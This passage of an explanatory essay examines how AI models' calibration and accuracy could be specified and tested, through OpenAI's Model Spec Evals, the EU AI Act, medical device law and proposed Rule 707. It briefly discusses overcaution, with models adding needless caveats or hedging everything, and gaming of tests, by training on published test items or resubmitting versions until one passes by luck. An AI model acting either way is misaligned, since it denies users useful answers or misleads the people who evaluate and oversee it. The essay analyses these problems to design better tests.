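Anthropic's equivalent for its Claude models, *Claude's Constitution*, also asks for calibrated confidence and rejects "watered-down, hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" help. Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, and accepts that judgment comes "at some expense of predictability, transparency, and evaluability". It thinks clear rules make most sense where mistakes are so serious that people need to predict and evaluate the model's behaviour. By that criterion, a diagnosis that a doctor will act on seems to call for a rule. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company says some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. A hospital buying a specialised model should therefore ask which rules apply.

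Both companies describe these documents as aims. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI's current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution.

### How OpenAI tests compliance

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's test of whether its models follow the Spec. The test has 596 short conversations, written with help from models such as GPT-5, which cover 225 clauses. Each conversation has a rubric that explains what compliance means in that case. For example, if a developer has told a chatbot to answer only with a single haiku, it must not write three, even if a user asks it to. Researchers reviewed every conversation and rubric by hand and checked that the rubrics correctly classified sample responses that people had labelled as compliant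 or not.

The model under test responds to each conversation once. GPT-5 Thinking then reads the Spec, the conversation and the rubric, and scores the response from 1 to 7. It does this five times, and the response counts as compliant if the median score is 6 or 7.

| Model | Compliant responses |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
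| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

With 596 conversations, the two-percentage-point gap between the top two models could easily be due to chance. The top-scoring model, GPT-5 Thinking, was also the grader. The checks on the rubrics reduce the room for bias, but GPT-5 Thinking may still grade responses like its own too leniently. Repeating the test with a grader from another company would help show whether it does.

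Guo and Wolfe list honesty and transparency among the areas that have improved. In almost every main section of the Spec, GPT-5 Thinking scored at least 10 points higher than GPT-4o. Some of that gain is expected, because the Spec has changed since OpenAI trained the older models. Guo and Wolfe also warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since the test doesn't weight clauses by importance or by how often they matter in real use.

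The results are weak evidence about any one clause, because each has fewer than three conversations on average. A model that broke a clause in a third of conversations would still pass three in a row 30% of the time.

A test of this kind can't establish calibration. Suppose a user asks for the population of a small town and the model writes "probably about 4,000". The grader can see the hedge, but whether "probably" is the right one depends on how often the model is right when it uses that word. To measure that, a tester would need many such answers and a record of which were correct. The right amount of hedging also differs between models. A model that has learned the town's census figure should state it plainly, while one that is guessing should indicate that, but the same rubric is applied to both. Full Fact's daily questions can detect a model that gives 4,000 one day and 9,000 the next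 with equal confidence, but this test can't, because it uses only one response per conversation.

OpenAI lists "calibrated expression of uncertainty" among behaviours that often need their own training techniques and fail in their own ways, and says it has separate tests for truthfulness and sycophancy. Developers publish some of these results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 gives the share of the model's factual claims that were wrong and, for the SimpleQA benchmark, the shares of questions it answered correctly and wrongly. These figures show how often the model errs, but readers can't judge its calibration without also knowing how confident it was in each answer.

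### What the law covers

A legal standard could apply to a system's average accuracy, to the uncertainty it reports in a single case, or to its reasons. The table shows how far four sets of rules cover each.

| Rules | Status | Average accuracy | Uncertainty in a single case | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Main duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Must be "appropriate", and the developer must declare it | No specific duty | People can ask for an explanation of some decisions |
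| US medical device law | In force | The maker must show that the device works for its stated use | No general duty | Some software is exempt if doctors can review the basis for its advice |
| EU medical device law | In force | The maker must state the limits of accuracy | No general duty | No general duty |
| Proposed US Federal Rule of Evidence 707 | Under further study | The method must be reliable | The method must be reliably applied to the case | No explanation required as such |

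The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts most of its duties on systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or score credit. A general chatbot does not become high-risk just because people ask it medical questions. Under an amendment that took effect in July 2026, the duties start on 2 December 2027 for systems with uses listed in the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, including medical devices. But in December 2025 the European Commission proposed removing most of these duties from medical devices, so the duties may never apply in full to the hospital's model.

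Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", which the developer must declare in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, those instructions must also describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy and, when appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people. This should help the second hospital, which has a different make of scanner. A developer who tested the model only on the first hospital's patients may not know that it relies on the scanner, but a change of equipment is foreseeable.

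These duties mostly concern the system as a whole, so a developer could declare 90% accuracy for a model that states 99% confidence in every answer. Article 13 also calls for information that helps users interpret the output, and a misleading 99% arguably violates this. But the Act doesn't define what a confidence figure has to mean.

Article 86 lets people ask an organisation for the "main elements" of certain decisions that significantly affect them, if it based those decisions on a high-risk system. The organisation has to explain its decision, but doesn't have to test whether the reasons it gives produced the model's output.

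Two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing technical standards for the Act. Once the EU has formally adopted a standard, regulators presume that a developer who follows it meets the duties it covers, so the standards will strongly influence what "appropriate" means in practice. Delays in writing them were a main reason for postponing the duties. If the standard on accuracy includes a measure of calibration, the Act will in effect cover uncertainty as well.

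### Medical devices that learn from data

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most AI-based medical devices before they go on sale. It assesses each device for a stated use, typically by the shares of ill and healthy patients that the device identifies correctly. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommends that makers report these results with confidence intervals and separately for relevant groups of patients. The intervals show how precisely the device's average accuracy is known, but not how much confidence its result for an individual patient warrants.

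Another problem is that the maker of a learned device may want to retrain it. Since 2022, US law has allowed the maker to submit a plan for future changes along with the device. The plan describes the changes, the tests that each new version must pass, and the risks and benefits. If the FDA accepts the plan, those changes don't need a new application. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the plan should also include a new calibration test for each version.

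Under a 2016 US law, software that advises doctors does not count as a medical device if it meets several conditions. One is that doctors can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify for this exemption. A program that reads heart scans would therefore need FDA review, while one that suggests a diagnosis from written records might not.

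The condition is sensible if the doctor really does the review, but it is weak protection when he is in a hurry.

EU medical device law requires makers of diagnostic devices to ensure that the devices are accurate enough for their purpose and to state the limits of that accuracy. For all but the lowest-risk devices, an independent body checks the maker's evidence, and significant changes usually need its approval. Similar to the American plan, the AI Act doesn't require a new assessment for changes that the developer specified in advance and that were included in the original assessment.

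### Machine output as evidence in court

American federal courts already test expert testimony under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision allows judges applying the rule to consider, among other things, a method's known or potential error rate. Proposed Rule 707 would extend Rule 702's requirements to machine-generated evidence that a party presents without an expert. According to Stone's *New Evidence Rule 707 Would Set Standards for AI-Generated Courtroom Evidence*, the party would have to show that the output rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts.

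The last requirement comes closer to addressing the individual case than anything in the AI Act or medical device law. Suppose a face-matching program is right 99% of the time on passport photographs, and a prosecutor wants to use its match from a dark frame of security video. The judge would have to ask how the program performs on dark frames as well as on passport photographs, so the prosecutor would need test results on similar images. The rule still wouldn't require the program to output a probability for this match, or require that probability to be calibrated.

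The proposal has stalled. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) heard testimony at two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. In the law firm Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, Williams (2026) reports that the committee that oversees it decided in June 2026 not to act for now and sent the rule back for revision and study. According to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026), the advisory committee planned a small autumn conference on the draft.

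The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, and the Justice Department argued that Rule 702 already covers AI-generated evidence. According to testimony in a packet from U.S. Courts (2026), parties are unlikely to offer such technical evidence without an expert. If that is right, the rule would do little good or harm.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objects that the draft rule covers too much, because "machine-generated evidence", taken literally, includes any computer printout. The draft exempts simple scientific instruments, but it is unclear whether a printout would qualify. Limiting the rule to learned systems would exclude printouts, but it would also exclude hand-coded forensic programs, whose errors can be just as serious. It may be better to define the evidence by its use. If a court would require an expert to defend a conclusion, a program's version of that conclusion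 should meet the same test.

### A requirement that someone could test

A tester can't work out from "be calibrated" or "achieve appropriate accuracy" which cases to use or when a model has failed. A regulator or hospital could turn these phrases into a requirement like the following one for a model that diagnoses heart conditions.

| Element | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model gives a diagnosis (ill or not ill) only when it is "at least 90% sure", and otherwise refers the patient to a specialist |
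| Task population | Adults referred with a suspected heart condition, in order of arrival, at hospitals that supplied no training data |
| Source of truth | The diagnosis that two cardiologists reach after 90 days of follow-up without seeing the model's output, with a third to settle disagreements |
| Sample size | 385 of the model's diagnoses |
| Measures | The share of those diagnoses that are right, the share of patients who receive one, and the Brier score of the model's probabilities for all patients |
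| Limits | At least 335 right diagnoses (87%), a diagnosis for at least half the patients, and a Brier score better than the base rate's by more than chance would explain |
| Subgroups | The same sample size and accuracy limit for women, men, people over 65, and each make of scanner |
| Retesting | On new patients after any change to the model, its prompt or its method of estimating confidence, and at least once a year |

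The sample size comes from the margin of error for a proportion. With n independent cases and a true proportion p, the 95% margin is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

This is largest when p is 0.5. To keep it within five percentage points whatever the true proportion is, the tester needs

n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² = 384.2,

or 385 cases. For a proportion near 90%, the same number gives a margin of three points.

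That margin explains why the accuracy limit is 87% instead of 90%. With a limit of 90%, a model that is right exactly 90% of the time would fail about half its tests by chance. With a limit of 335 out of 385, that model passes about 98% of the time. A model that is right 85% of the time passes about 15% of the time, and one that is right 80% of the time passes less than once in a thousand tests. A regulator who considers 15% too high can raise the limit or the sample size. Deciding what rate is acceptable is a value judgment of the kind Rudner described. The limit also counts missed illnesses and false alarms equally, so a regulator who thinks missed illnesses are worse should set a separate limit for them.

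The other two limits block easy ways to pass. If only 10% of patients are ill, a program that calls everyone healthy will be right 90% of the time, but its Brier score will be no better than that of predicting the base rate for every patient. A model that diagnoses only the most obvious cases could also have high accuracy, but it would fail the requirement to diagnose half the patients.

Testing subgroups separately requires many more patients. If the model gives a diagnosis for half the patients, 385 diagnoses require 770 patients. If 10% of patients are scanned on a particular make of machine, collecting 385 diagnoses for that make would require 7,700 patients taken in order of arrival, so the testers would have to seek out some patients scanned on it. Testing more groups also gives a model more chances to fail by bad luck. With five groups, a model that is right 90% of the time in each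 has up to about a 12% chance of failing at least one. The calculation also assumes independent cases, but patients at one hospital share the same staff and equipment. Testing 770 patients at one hospital therefore gives less evidence about other hospitals than testing 77 at each of ten.

### Objections to making it mandatory

Developers will try to pass any mandatory test, and some ways of passing don't improve the model. The Brier limit deals with systems that pass calibration tests without knowledge, but developers can also train on the test itself. OpenAI has published its Model Spec conversations, which lets outsiders criticise them but also lets any developer train models on them. A mandatory test would therefore need patient cases that the developer has never seen.

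Even when models are tested on new patients, a developer can keep submitting versions until one passes by luck. If a developer submits ten versions that are each right 85% of the time, and each has an independent 15% chance of passing, there is an 80% chance that at least one will pass. The tester should therefore count all the developer's attempts and make the limit stricter after each failure. Checking a sample of diagnoses after the model is in use would also catch a model that passed by luck.

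A second worry is that rules against confident mistakes will make models hedge everything. A company that can be fined for wrong answers but not for useless ones has a reason to add a warning to every reply. Based on its current understanding, Anthropic is concerned that narrow rules can have wider effects. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help on emotional topics might learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is helping. A legally required disclaimer could plausibly have the same effect.

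This is a good argument against prescribing particular warnings, but a weaker one against the requirement above, which prescribes only one label and penalises a model that refers too many patients to specialists. Developers also have commercial reasons to avoid needless caution. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced both unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing". The company evidently regards both as faults, and a calibration test can show whether a change has made a model too cautious or too confident.

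Testing costs about the same for a small company as for a large one, so it could drive small developers out of the market. If two cardiologists each spend 20 minutes on each of 770 patients, the diagnoses take more than 500 hours of specialists' time, before any subgroup tests. A public body or a group of hospitals could reduce the cost by collecting the cases once and testing every developer's model on them, but it would have to keep the cases secret and replace them regularly. The AI Act instead lowers some fees for small companies.

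Exempting small developers altogether would be harder to defend, because a wrong diagnosis does the same harm whoever made the model. It makes more sense for the requirement to depend on the stakes, with a full test for diagnoses and perhaps none for drafting letters. A developer that can't afford the full test could also make a weaker claim. Without hundreds of checked cases, it has little basis for the label "at least 90% sure", but it could still sell the model as a tool that suggests conditions for a doctor to investigate.

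The requirement is least useful for tasks with no agreed right answer, such as moral questions or the choice between a laptop and a tablet. OpenAI argues that intelligence alone doesn't settle which trade-offs a model should make. Its own test avoids this problem by using a rubric to define compliance, so it measures agreement with OpenAI's policy but can't show that the policy is right. Forecasts are easier to test, because testers can wait for the outcomes or use recently settled questions.

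When a model's answers can't be checked against outcomes, a regulator could still require that they be coherent, stay the same when the user rewords the question, and cite sources that support them. These tests can expose a bad answer, but an answer that passes them may still be wrong. So a regulator could also prohibit developers from attaching confidence figures to any kind of answer if they have no outcomes to check those figures against. A chatbot could then recommend a laptop and explain why, but it couldn't claim to be 95% sure.
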